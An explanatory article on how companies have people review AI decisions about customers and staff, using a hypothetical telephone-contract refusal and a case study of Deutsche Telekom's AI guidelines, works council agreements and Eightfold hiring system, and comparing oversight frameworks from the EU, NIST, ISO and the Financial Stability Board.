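# Human review of AI decisions in companies, and the limits of checking afterwards

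## What it means for a person to review an AI decision

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines what an AI system has produced about someone and has the power to change it. Companies use AI systems to screen job applicants, approve credit and flag suspected fraud, and many promise that a person can check and correct the result. Review appeals to people on moral grounds, because they want somebody to answer for decisions that affect them, and on practical grounds, because a person might catch the system's mistakes. How often reviewers catch mistakes is less clear than companies' promises suggest. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. Anyone assessing a promise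 of human review should therefore ask when the review reduces the number of wrong decisions that stand.

In a hypothetical example, a telephone company sells two-year contracts that include an expensive handset, and it uses an AI system to accept or refuse applicants. The system compares each application with payment records and estimates how likely the applicant is to stop paying. One applicant, Anna Weber, has always paid her bills, but the system matches her with a namesake who has not and refuses her application. The refusal is wrong because the company's own rules, applied to the true facts, would give her the contract. The rules themselves can also be bad, and a clerk who shares the system's bad rule will agree with its output. The EDPS gives the example of loan and insurance prices that both the system and the reviewer set too high.

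### Automated decisions and decision support

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the telephone company, the payment records yield a prediction, say a 30 percent probability that the applicant will stop paying. The recommendation is to refuse the application, the decision is the company's refusal, and the execution is sending Weber the letter and closing the file.

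An automated decision is one that a system produces about a person or case and that takes effect without a human judging that case. If the software sends the letter by itself, Weber has received an automated decision. In decision support, the system makes a recommendation and a person decides, as when a clerk opens the file, sees the recommendation and chooses what to do.

In practice, there can be almost no difference between a system that recommends and one that decides alone. The EDPS points out that by the time a recommendation reaches the clerk, the system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody but frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises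 deployers (the organisations that use an AI system, as opposed to the providers that supply it) to treat the system as if it operated alone and to organise oversight accordingly. The law has a separate test for what counts as automated.

### Before, during and after

A person can review Weber's case at three points. Approval happens before the refusal takes effect, and no letter goes out until a clerk has signed. Monitoring happens while the system runs, and the letters go out automatically at the end of the day unless a clerk watching the queue stops one. Post-hoc review happens after Weber has her letter, perhaps because she has appealed by asking the company to look again, or because the company rechecks a sample of its refusals.

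Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate and monitoring to a switch. With approval, no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it, whereas monitoring lets every decision take effect unless a person intervenes. If the clerk responsible is ill, applications awaiting approval pile up and somebody soon notices, but under monitoring the wrong refusals go out and nothing looks unusual. Baum and Laux find the same difference in kind between two adjacent levels of a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto.

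Having a person approve every case takes the most work, though it sounds safest. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and recorded how people experienced the task rather than their error rates, but they show how quickly reviewers run short of time for each case.

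A check is monitoring if the decision has not yet taken effect and post-hoc review if it has, however long the wait. A clerk who reads refusals that the company holds for a week before release can still stop each one, but a clerk who reads the log an hour after the letters have gone out cannot. According to Baum and Laux, a periodic post-hoc check changes how the system handles future cases but does not change past ones. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential for the same reason.

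Companies that promise a correction afterwards mean another kind of review, in which they reopen one person's case. This lets Weber send proof that she is not her namesake, which no clerk could have found in the file on the first day. The new decision replaces the old one, but how much it repairs depends on what has happened between the two decisions.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe these arrangements with three phrases. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote for the European Commission, brought them together. A human is *in the loop* if they can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A human is *on the loop* if they can intervene during the system's design and then monitor its operation. A human is *in command* if they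 can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

At the telephone company, the clerk who signs each refusal is in the loop. The team that sets the refusal threshold and monitors the queue is on the loop. The board is in command when it decides, for instance, that the system may accept applicants on its own but may never refuse them.

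Other authors use the same words differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises a research usage in which people on the loop are supervisors who step in only when necessary, a definition that does not include design. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for cases where no decision can be made without the person, whereas the expert group asked only that the person be able to intervene. A clerk who has two hours to veto each refusal is therefore in the loop under the group's definition but on the loop under Baum and Laux's. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" tells its customers little unless it also says when that person looks at a decision and what happens if the person does nothing. None of these phrases refers to reopening a single case after the decision. The closest provision in the guidelines is accessible redress, which the group placed under accountability,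 separate from oversight.

### One case or the whole system

In a human review, a person checks whether the system was right to refuse Weber. A system audit examines how the system performs over many cases, and it can find errors that reading single files will not reveal. Suppose the system refuses applicants from one district far more often than their payment records justify. Each refusal may look defensible, because most files contain some weak point, and the pattern appears only when thousands of files are compared. But an audit that finds 95 percent of decisions correct does not show whether Weber's refusal was one of them, and Weber still has no contract.

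*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference in terms of layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer watches results over many patients and eventually retrains the model to prevent future harm. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold several of these roles, and information has to pass between them. If the clerk corrects Weber's file but tells nobody, the matching fault remains and can affect the next two people who share a name.

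### Preventing, detecting, correcting

Internal control, the branch of management concerned with errors and fraud, has three kinds of checks. Preventive controls make errors less likely, detective controls find errors that have occurred, and corrective controls repair them. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) illustrates all three with a purchase. A supervisor's approval before the purchase is a preventive control. The accounting staff's comparison of the order, invoice and delivery record before payment is a detective control, and whatever they do about a discrepancy is a corrective control. Internal audit is separate from all three because auditors test whether the controls exist and work, which requires independence from daily operations.

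The same clerk, with the same skill and evidence, can provide any of these controls, depending on when and how the clerk acts. If the clerk notices on Monday, before the refusal letter goes out, that Weber's birth date differs from the debtor's, and accepts her application, the control is preventive because the company never refuses her. If the letter has already gone out, and the clerk finds the file on Tuesday in a sample of Monday's refusals and marks it as wrong, the control is detective, and Weber still has no contract. If the clerk then withdraws the refusal on Wednesday and offers her a contract, the control is corrective.

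The label also depends on which event is used as the reference point. In the New Jersey example, the accounting staff detect a faulty purchase and thereby prevent a faulty payment. For decisions about people, the natural reference point is the moment the decision takes effect for the person concerned. A promise to correct errors after that moment is a weak control, because the error has to happen first and somebody then has to find it. In its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells federal managers to prioritize prevention.

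### What there is to count

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to measure human review of software that reads invoices and bank statements. Each review ends in one of four ways: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Lonkar presents no data, but the framework applies to any queue of AI outputs, and companies can use it to measure review instead of assuming that a checkpoint is evidence of safety.

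The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer recognises as wrong. A false alarm occurs when a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the system's output with a different decision, and the override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that are overridden. Rewording Weber's refusal letter is not an override, because the decision stays the same. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for recording how people and AI systems work together, uses "override" more broadly, but it includes a marker that separates refined outputs from substituted decisions. Many substitutions suggest that the system's judgement is faulty, whereas many refinements suggest that it reaches the right decision in the wrong way.

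The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but it is not very informative on its own. Suppose the system gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong, and two clerks each review all 1,000 and correct every error they recognise.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, of 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed, of 950 | 19 | 39 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
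| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Wrong decisions that stand | 39 | 79 |

The two clerks each change 49 outputs. Clerk A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 39, while Clerk B raises it to 79, so the company would make fewer wrong decisions without Clerk B's review.

A reviewer who recognises an error may not be free to correct it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

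Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to stop checking, even when other evidence shows the recommendation is wrong. Experiments have measured it in several professions. One reason to expect it is that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer errs independently of the machine, as Ghanem (2026) observes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software. A clerk who opens Weber's file under the heading "refuse: unpaid debts" will look for debts and find those of Weber's namesake.

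### Two hard cases

A clerk who signs every AI recommendation without examining the case is not reviewing the decisions. On the organisation chart, this is decision support, and Baum and Laux would also place the clerk in the loop, because the signature is mandatory, however routine it has become. But since nobody has judged the case, a refusal the clerk signs is still an automated decision. The EDPS reports the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions that follow a system's recommendations in this way.

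A clerk who signs without checking is hard to tell from a careful one who happens to agree with the system. If the system errs in 5 percent of cases and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 files in a row are all correct is about 36 percent, so 20 signatures without an override don't show whether the clerk is checking. The chance that 200 in a row are all correct is about one in 28,500, so a clerk who has signed 200 without an override has almost certainly let errors through.

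Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see that intervention is needed, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, did not meet the last condition. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, had the power and understanding to stop them. Management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review, which need not mean they were lazy.

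A manager who reads monthly statistics and never opens a file is not doing human review either, because the manager examines no individual output. This is a limited system audit, and the New Jersey Comptroller's office would class it as a detective control, alongside other periodic reviews of performance figures. The problems a manager can detect this way depend on the figures. If refusals rise from 8 to 12 percent, the cause may be a fault in the system or riskier applicants that month, and the manager cannot tell which without a sample of rechecked cases or a count of successful appeals.

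Even so, the manager may do more good than the clerk, whose signatures protect nobody. If the manager's figures lead the company to fix the faulty name matching, every later applicant who might have been mistaken for someone with the same name will benefit. Baum and Laux similarly argue that capable supervision from outside the process can protect people better than perfunctory approval within it. Weber benefits only if the manager also has the old refusals reopened. Until then, the company cannot truthfully tell her that a person has reviewed her case.

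## How Deutsche Telekom checks AI decisions and lets people contest them

Deutsche Telekom, Europe's largest telecommunications company, employs around 200,000 people, more than 79,000 of them in Germany. These figures come from *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement* (Bargmann 2025), a portrait of the company's AI agreements for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German trade unions. Deutsche Telekom says it uses several hundred AI systems, and its chief executive puts the number of AI and data projects at more than 500 (TelecomTV, *Deutsche Telekom CEO hails another record year*).

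Deutsche Telekom's arrangements are well documented, partly because it has agreed many of them in writing with its works council, the elected body that represents its employees. Most provide for checks on a whole system, before or during its use. Only a few provide for review of an individual decision, and those are for employees. The company makes no comparable promise to customers, and it does not appear to have published figures on how often a review has changed a result.

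### Nine guidelines and a stop switch

In 2018 Deutsche Telekom adopted nine self-imposed rules, its *Digital Ethics Guidelines on AI*. The company promises, among other things, that a human always remains responsible (number 1), that customers can tell when they are dealing with an AI system (number 4), and that it analyses and documents its systems thoroughly (number 6). It now ranks the guidelines alongside its Code of Conduct.

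Guideline 7, headed "We keep control," comes closest to a promise of correction. The company says it can stop its AI systems at any time with a "kill switch" and would rather stop a system than continue with possibly manipulated data. It can also reset a system to remove false or biased data. It monitors its systems' inputs and decisions to improve the quality of those decisions.

These measures apply to a system already in use and mostly protect people whose cases come later. Suppose a corrupted file causes a credit-checking system to refuse good customers for a week. The stop switch ends the refusals and the reset removes the bad file. But the customers refused that week still have no contract unless somebody goes back through their applications, and guideline 7 doesn't commit the company to doing that. The introduction to the guidelines does mention people who cannot alter a result that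 affects them, but it states only that they should be able to understand the result.

A note in the preamble to the guidelines excludes the effects of AI on jobs at Deutsche Telekom. According to Bargmann, management wrote the guidelines largely without the group works council, which represents employees across all the group's German companies and whose main concern was how AI would affect staff. The guidelines also don't cover T-Mobile US, the American subsidiary, which has its own Responsible AI Policy according to Deutsche Telekom's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2025*. Suppliers must ensure that a responsible person can stop or switch off their AI systems at any time, so the promise of a stop switch also covers software the company buys.

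### Checks before a system goes into use

Since 2020 the company has put new AI systems through a Digital Ethics Assessment, part of a wider check on security and data privacy that every technology, product or platform must pass before the company uses or sells it. Deutsche Telekom's *The EU AI Act at Telekom* calls the wider check the Digital Trust Assessment and describes the ethics assessment as gradually merging into it. The company's September 2026 press briefing, *Medienbriefing KI & Ethik*, still uses the older name, Privacy and Security Assessment.

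In *More than technology*, Wisselink (2025), a product manager at Deutsche Telekom's IT services company T-Systems, writes that all of the group's AI systems must go through the assessment, and that it records every use case and model centrally. Deutsche Telekom also reports that it reviewed all its AI applications in the EU for practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, and found no sign of any. Both are company statements, and neither includes the number of systems examined, sent back or refused.

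The people who build the systems do much of the checking themselves. Detecon's *Digital ethics framework for Deutsche Telekom*, a marketing case study by a consultancy in the Telekom group, lists self-assessment tools that data scientists and product managers use to analyse technical risks and verify that they have met their obligations. A guide to professional ethics for AI developers at Deutsche Telekom advises them to contact the company's Digital Ethics team when in doubt. Self-assessment makes it feasible to cover hundreds of systems, and developers know their own product best. But they also want it to launch, and they can only report the risks they have thought of. Detecon states that the framework could reduce compliance risks by up to 50 percent and costs by up to 30 percent, but these figures are experts' estimates, not measurements.

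An assessment of this kind is a preventive control. It can stop a system that gives staff no way to intervene, or one trained on unsuitable data. But it takes place before Anna Weber applies, so it cannot find an error like the mix-up between her and her namesake.

The company has since added a governance structure to the assessment. On 25 September 2024 it joined the AI Pact, a European Commission scheme whose members volunteer to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify their high-risk systems and train their staff. Deutsche Telekom lists a steering authority, a technical authority and a regulatory authority as the three bodies that govern AI in the group, but does not specify in its description which of them can order a system to be stopped.

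The same company page contains a self-test for employees who use AI, the AI ICARE Check. One item is a human-in-the-loop approach, meant to ensure that humans review AI decisions "and/or" account for them. The "or" allows people to account for decisions they haven't reviewed, and a head of department can do that for ten thousand decisions a month.

### What the Manifesto promises employees

Deutsche Telekom's *KI Manifest*, or AI Manifesto, is an agreement that the company and its group works council signed in Bonn on 21 October 2022. According to its press material, the company announced it in 2023. The agreement applies to the German parts of the group, and Bargmann reports that management sees no need to extend it to the rest of Europe.

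Two clauses deal with individual decisions. Under one, only human decision-makers may draw conclusions about personnel when those conclusions have legal or similarly significant effects on employees. This wording follows Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The clause is a preventive control, because a system may recommend a transfer or promotion but a person must decide.

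The other clause lets employees who are indirectly affected by a machine's conclusions seek a correction afterwards, by requiring the people responsible to review the system's decision. The word "indirectly" fits the rest of the agreement, because a system that may only make recommendations affects employees through the people who follow them. For example, an engineer who loses a project to a colleague with a higher score could use this clause to have someone review the score.

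The clause is one sentence long, and the Manifesto does not set a deadline for the review or require written reasons. It does not bar the manager who followed the recommendation from carrying out the review, and it has no rule on what happens to the project in the meantime. Nor does it state that the reviewer can change the outcome, though a review without that power would be pointless. The signatories called the document a set of first principles and planned to add detailed rules in an annex to their agreement on IT systems, so some of these gaps may have closed since.

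Further clauses require the company to check systems in use, and the risk class it has given them, by fixed rules and whenever there is good reason. Works councils can also demand unscheduled monitoring from the people responsible for a system if there is some indication that staff are using it in breach of what the two sides agreed, or that it is developing in the wrong direction. This is in effect a right to call for a system audit, which a works council might use if the software kept recommending the same few people for training.

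Employees can also report improper use of AI to the works council or a joint expert group without consequences under employment law, or use the company's existing compliance hotline. This protection is especially important for human review, because a colleague in the same department would probably be the first to know if reviewers were signing recommendations without reading them.

Some uses of AI are banned outright, so they produce no conclusions for a person to review. Deutsche Telekom may not use AI to infer employees' political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation, to analyse or influence their emotions, or to attribute character traits to them.

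### The joint expert group

Management and the works council each send four permanent members to the expert group, and each side has to vote as a block, so the group can only recommend what both sides accept. It makes recommendations on systems that pose a high risk to employees. If the two sides disagree about how risky a system is, either can ask the group for its own risk classification. The Manifesto gives the group no power to switch a system off.

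The group's first task was to accompany tests of five systems that were already running, so that the two sides could learn how to classify risk. Bargmann reports that by September 2025 the group had checked five applications for conformity with the agreed rules. The matching number suggests that these were the five planned tests, although Bargmann does not say so. Five is few compared with the several hundred systems in use, even excluding the many that have nothing to do with staff. Checking that an application conforms to the rules also does not establish whether its individual outputs are right.

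The Manifesto provides for some outside scrutiny. The works council can commission an external expert, and since 2021 German law has made that easier when AI is involved. But the assessment of a system's wider consequences goes to MMS, a company in the Telekom group, or to an organisation with similar experience.

### The system profile and the five levels

In *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) studied how the works council applies these rules. They analysed the agreements, interviewed members of the group works council and followed a works council committee over two years. First, management tells the works council about a planned system as early as possible. The two sides then draw up a system profile, a standard description that the company already used for other software.

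For AI, the Manifesto adds entries to the profile, including the data sources and their reliability, a description of the model, and how far the system may draw conclusions on its own. Management also has to propose a risk class with reasons, and to set out how it will evaluate the model in operation and what it will do in an emergency. The profile must include evidence on accuracy and bias only where it exists, so a works council can receive a complete profile of a system whose error rate nobody has measured.

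The profile leads to one of five levels of criticality, which Haipeter and colleagues describe as follows.

| Level | Possible harm to employees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (green) | Little or none | No special rules |
| 2 (yellow) | Some, for example because software reduces what employees can decide for themselves | Management must be transparent, assess the risks and set up controls |
| 3 and 4 (orange) | Regular or significant, for example through sensors that record behaviour | Approval before use, or a ban if necessary |
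| 5 (red) | Unacceptable, for example monitoring of performance that affects pay | The works council rejects it, and management cannot proceed without its consent |

At level 1, the two sides usually close the profile and the existing agreement on IT systems applies unchanged. From level 2 up, they renegotiate parts of the agreement. A level 5 system can still go ahead in part if an evaluation shows that it is technically unable to do the monitoring that led to that rating.

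These levels mainly grade surveillance and loss of autonomy because German law gives works councils a veto over technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, but no general veto over technology that is often wrong. A system that monitored nobody but regularly ranked capable people too low would be a serious problem for them, yet the description of the five levels would not clearly put it near the top.

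Members of the works council told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often only because of a misunderstanding. This could be because early talks resolve problems before they become conflicts, or because problems go unnoticed. The interviews aren't enough to tell which, since they record only one side's view. Haipeter and colleagues write that the rules were still in a learning phase a year after the Manifesto and that researchers need to study how the rules work in practice.

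### Eightfold, a system that ranks people

The most detailed example of these rules at work is Eightfold, a personnel system that uses AI to match people to jobs and projects. Deutsche Telekom had around 4,000 vacancies in 2024. Recruiters needed six working days to produce a shortlist and about 40 more to choose from it, and applicants might go elsewhere in the meantime. Management and the works council negotiated over 20 days from the summer of 2023, concluded a pilot agreement early in 2024 and updated it that August. Bargmann's account is the main public source on the agreement.

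The matching software uses the job advertisement to propose a calibration, which is a set of values for the job title, skills, experience and "ideal candidate". It can mark each value as preferred, required or excluded. The recruiter can change the calibration, together with the hiring manager if necessary. The software then reads CVs and skill profiles, recognises qualifications even when people describe them in different words, and compares each person's job title, work experience, education and skills with the calibration. It also predicts skills that a person probably has but did not list. It gives each candidate a match score and recommends those who fit best.

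The agreement bars the AI from using age, gender or disability for matching or any prediction, although Eightfold stores these data. It also excludes health data and, to Bargmann's surprise, performance appraisals. The company may train the AI only on anonymised data.

The ban on using gender or disability also prevents the AI from favouring applicants on those grounds. Deutsche Telekom has rules that favour women, severely disabled people and internal applicants in certain cases, and some selection rules differ between its companies and sites. The AI applies none of these rules, so the recruiter has to remember them and take them into account when making the final decision. A recruiter who simply accepts the top recommendation may break one of them.

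### What the final decision rests on

The pilot agreement prohibits automated decisions. Eightfold serves as decision support, and humans alone take decisions that affect personnel.

Bargmann doubts that this settles the matter. If every step except the last runs automatically, a human formally makes the decision, "but on what basis?" Other questions in the portrait are how strongly recruiters depend on the recommendation, how often they will depart from it, and how they will justify themselves if they do and turn out to be wrong. The last question points to an imbalance, because a recruiter who follows the score and hires badly can cite the score, while one who ignores it has to defend a personal judgement.

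Recruiters have information that the AI lacks, because they interview candidates and can judge whether someone would work well in a team. They also know the local selection rules and usually decide together with the manager concerned. The works council has a legal right to a hearing before an appointment, where it can check whether the company followed the agreed rules, though its control over project assignments is weaker. All this gives recruiters grounds for disagreeing with a score and puts them in a better position than a clerk who sees only the file the machine has prepared.

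All of this helps only the candidates whom a recruiter considers. Bargmann points out that people with unusual careers tend to drop out at the matching stage, because they do not meet the criteria and no recruiter sees them. In a hypothetical vacancy with 200 applicants, 12 could do the job well. The software places eight of them among the 20 applicants that the recruiter reads, and the other four among the 180 that the recruiter never opens. Reading the 20 more carefully cannot recover those four, and missing them does not lower the recruiter's detection rate, because the recruiter never reviewed them. Their rejection comes very close to an automated decision, which the rules of the process forbid.

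The agreement lets recruiters relax the criteria step by step if the software finds too few suitable people. But if the list is already full of conventional candidates, recruiters have no reason to look further. Florian Haggenmiller of the trade union ver.di adds, in an interview for the portrait, that companies often ask for more than a job needs and applicants copy the inflated wording into their CVs. The AI cannot recognise this, but a person who knows the job could, preferably during calibration, because an exaggerated requirement at that point distorts every later score.

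The other difficulty is that reviewers may lack the time to check. Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the works council's IT committee, told Bargmann that recruiters had extra work during the pilot because they were using the old and new systems side by side, while management expected the same efficiency as before. He warned that this could lead people to adopt the AI's recommendations unchecked. This is an interested party's warning, not a measurement, but the company has since given no sign of relaxing its expectations. In October 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsche Telekom will durch KI-Einsatz Milliarden sparen* (2026) reported a plan to save 2.5 billion euros a year by 2030 through AI and automation. Deutsche Telekom concedes in a 2026 briefing, in a passage on AI agents, that someone who clicks through thousands of approvals a day may have only nominal control.

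### Checking the pilot

Section 8 of the pilot agreement requires continuous evaluation of how Eightfold performs. Management surveys users and passes the results to the works council. Users can also complain. Management and the works council are also to assess the effects on employees, but the agreement doesn't specify how. Eightfold supplies annual reports by external auditors who test its algorithm for bias, among other things, and the works council regularly receives a summary. Warning mechanisms detect when the model starts to deviate, so that the company can fall back on other measures.

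These checks all examine a system in use. The auditors' reports are the most independent of them, but they cover the supplier's algorithm, and a fair algorithm can still produce poor shortlists if recruiters at Deutsche Telekom calibrate it badly. User surveys might reveal that if they include the right questions, so Bargmann wants the works council to help write the questionnaires instead of only receiving the answers.

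The works council also wants its own role in the software, with direct access for auditing, and this has been one of the two main points of conflict. Management objects that works councils rarely use such access when they have it. Bargmann partly agrees, because many council members lack the technical skills, but still counts independent access among the tools the council needs. According to Bargmann, the dispute returns with every new project. Management's objection is a better reason to train council members than to refuse them access, because without access the council depends on management and the supplier for nearly everything it knows about the system.

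Suriano also accuses the employer of sometimes not knowing what it has bought. When the works council asks for a feature, management often replies that it is technically impossible, but sometimes the feature turns out to exist in a different licence package. This is a practical problem for a company that wants to review AI decisions, because what a reviewer can see and change depends on which features the supplier has enabled.

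The agreement gives the works council the most leverage at the end of the pilot. Permanent use requires an evaluation and new negotiations, so the works council can demand changes and, in principle, even the removal of the software. Bargmann doubts that a conciliation board would order a company to scrap such a large system. By then, the company has moved its data and retrained its staff.

### Employees, applicants and customers

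An employee in Germany who thinks an AI system has treated them wrongly can ask for a review under the Manifesto, complain as a user of the software, or go to the works council, which can demand monitoring of the whole system. But the employee first has to know that something happened. When a project is filled, Eightfold notifies employees who expressed interest and were not chosen, but not those whom the AI itself had proposed as candidates. These employees may lose an assignment without learning that they were considered, so a right to request a review is of little use to them.

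The works council has a similar gap in its information. It has no report on how often employees register interest in projects without success, which Suriano regrets. Such a report would help the council recognise structural problems, and it intends to raise the matter in the evaluation.

External applicants are in a weaker position than employees. The introduction to the Manifesto mentions the company's responsibility towards both groups, but the clause on reviews covers only employees. The ban on automated decisions in the Eightfold agreement and the limits on data do protect applicants, but the company doesn't promise them that someone will look at their case again if they ask.

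Customers have the weakest means of contesting AI decisions under the company's own rules. The guidelines commit the company to telling customers when they are dealing with AI and how it uses their data, and in guideline 7 it promises that someone monitors the system. None of the nine guidelines entitles a customer to have a person re-examine a decision. Customers can still complain in the ordinary way, and data protection law gives them rights that do not depend on the guidelines.

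TelecomDrive's *Deutsche Telekom, Cognigy offer AI solution for customer contact management* reports one outside check on customer-facing AI, in which the auditing firm PwC examined Deutsche Telekom against criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The criteria include security, reliability, data quality and bias, and PwC confirmed that the company met them. This was a system audit and did not give customers a way to have a wrong answer corrected.

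### The missing figures

Deutsche Telekom does not appear to have published how many employees have requested a review under the Manifesto, how many decisions reviewers have changed, or how often it has used its stop switch. The September 2026 briefing describes the guidelines, the assessment and the Manifesto but gives none of these figures. The company does publish comparable figures in other areas. According to its Corporate Responsibility Report for 2025, auditors found 794 problems in 166 supplier audits, and suppliers had completed 95 percent of the corrective measures by the end of the year. The part of the report on the AI guidelines gives no similar figures for AI decisions.

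Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the right to a review works. If no employee has used it, the systems may be making few mistakes, or employees may not know when a system has affected them. If many have used it and reviewers have changed nothing, the reviewers may have been right to uphold every decision, or they may be deferring to the software. Similarly, if nobody has used the stop switch, it may not have been needed, or people may have been unwilling to press it.

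For Eightfold, at least, Deutsche Telekom should easily be able to count how often recruiters chose someone other than the best match, because the software records a score for every candidate and the company knows whom it hired. It could publish that override rate, which would begin to answer Bargmann's question about how often recruiters depart from the recommendation. To learn about the candidates no recruiter saw, the company would need someone to read a sample of their applications.

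## How ethical guidelines become checks on real decisions

Deutsche Telekom turned its promise to keep control of AI into a stop switch, which doesn't help a customer whose application a system has wrongly refused. In any company, the checks that staff carry out can fall short of the principle behind them. To turn a principle into checks, a company needs to state the principle, turn it into a requirement that someone could fail to meet, set up a control to meet that requirement, and gather evidence that the control works.

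### Four steps at the telephone company

Suppose the telephone company that refused Anna Weber adopts the principle "humans keep control". Nobody objects, partly because it doesn't yet commit anyone to anything. It could mean that the board can switch the system off, that a clerk approves every refusal, or that Weber can have her own case reconsidered.

The legal department chooses the second meaning and writes a requirement that a trained employee review every refusal before the letter goes out. An outsider could now find out whether the company does this, which is an improvement. But the requirement gives Weber no way to ask for a second review. The department also doesn't define "review", so an employee with no power to change a refusal could meet the requirement.

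The IT department then builds the control, a screen that shows the applicant's name, the system's recommendation and the reason, "unpaid debts". The clerk can click one button to confirm the refusal or another to reverse it. The system refuses 400 applications a day, and two clerks have five hours each to review them, which leaves 90 seconds per refusal. To notice that Weber is not the debtor, a clerk would have to look up the debtor's birth date in another program, which takes four minutes. Doing that for all 400 refusals would take almost 27 hours a day, and the two clerks have ten hours between them.

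As evidence, the company reports every month that its clerks reviewed 100 percent of refusals. The figure is true, but it shows only that a clerk pressed one of the two buttons each time. To learn how many wrong refusals the clerks stop, the company could add refusals it knows to be wrong to the queue and count how many the clerks reverse. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) includes the detection rate for such seeded errors among its indicators of whether oversight is real.

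Every department has done what the one before it asked, and the board may now believe that humans are in control. The company would do better to work backwards from a known error, such as a case of mistaken identity, and ask what a clerk would need to catch it. In this case, the clerk needs both birth dates on the same screen, where checking them takes seconds, and the company can then write that into the requirement.

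### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

The EU expert group followed a similar sequence in its 2019 guidelines. It derived seven requirements from four ethical principles, one of which is respect for human autonomy, and ended with questions for organisations to ask themselves, including who the "human in control" is and when that person can intervene. The group's revised Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (2020) covers training for the people who oversee a system, a way to stop an operation safely, precautions against overreliance, and redress for people the system harms. Organisations assess themselves, and the telephone company could truthfully answer several of these questions favourably while its clerks spend 90 seconds on each refusal.

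The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It lists outcomes for organisations to aim for, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations should define and document who oversees their AI systems and how, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that does not perform as intended. People affected by a system should be able to report problems and appeal outcomes, and the organisation should use their reports when it evaluates the system. NIST also wants organisations to check regularly whether their existing controls work, but lets them choose the measure.

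ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), from two international standards bodies, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls, including event logs and a way for outsiders to report harm, but an organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Only the accompanying guidance mentions reviewers with authority to override, as one possible form of oversight.

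The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives more detailed advice on reviewers in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026). It considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The Board says firms should document who is responsible at each stage and have staff who did not help build a system monitor it once it is live. Firms should also reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, track overrides and investigate reviewers who approve everything. The Board also counts customers' appeals as a form of oversight, which the EU expert group did not.

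| | Named reviewer | Authority to override | Route for complaints | Records | Measured result of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | The 2019 list asks who is in control | Yes, as one option | Yes, redress | Yes | No |
| NIST | Roles, not names | Yes, for failing systems | Yes, including appeals | Yes | Effectiveness of controls, by a measure the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Roles, not names | In guidance only | A channel for reporting harm | Yes | Only if the organisation sets such a target |
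| Financial Stability Board draft | Yes, responsible staff | Yes | Yes, including appeals | Yes | An assessment of whether reviewers are effective, with no set figure |

None of the four frameworks sets a minimum share of wrong decisions that reviewers must catch. This is understandable, since a figure that suited cancer scans would make little sense for telephone contracts. But a framework could require each organisation to set its own minimum and report whether its reviewers met it. Without such a rule, the telephone company can present its 100 percent review rate as proof that its reviews work.

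### What a certificate covers

The Financial Stability Board notes that an organisation needs a third-party audit to be certified under ISO/IEC 42001. This is an advantage over the EU list, which organisations fill in themselves.

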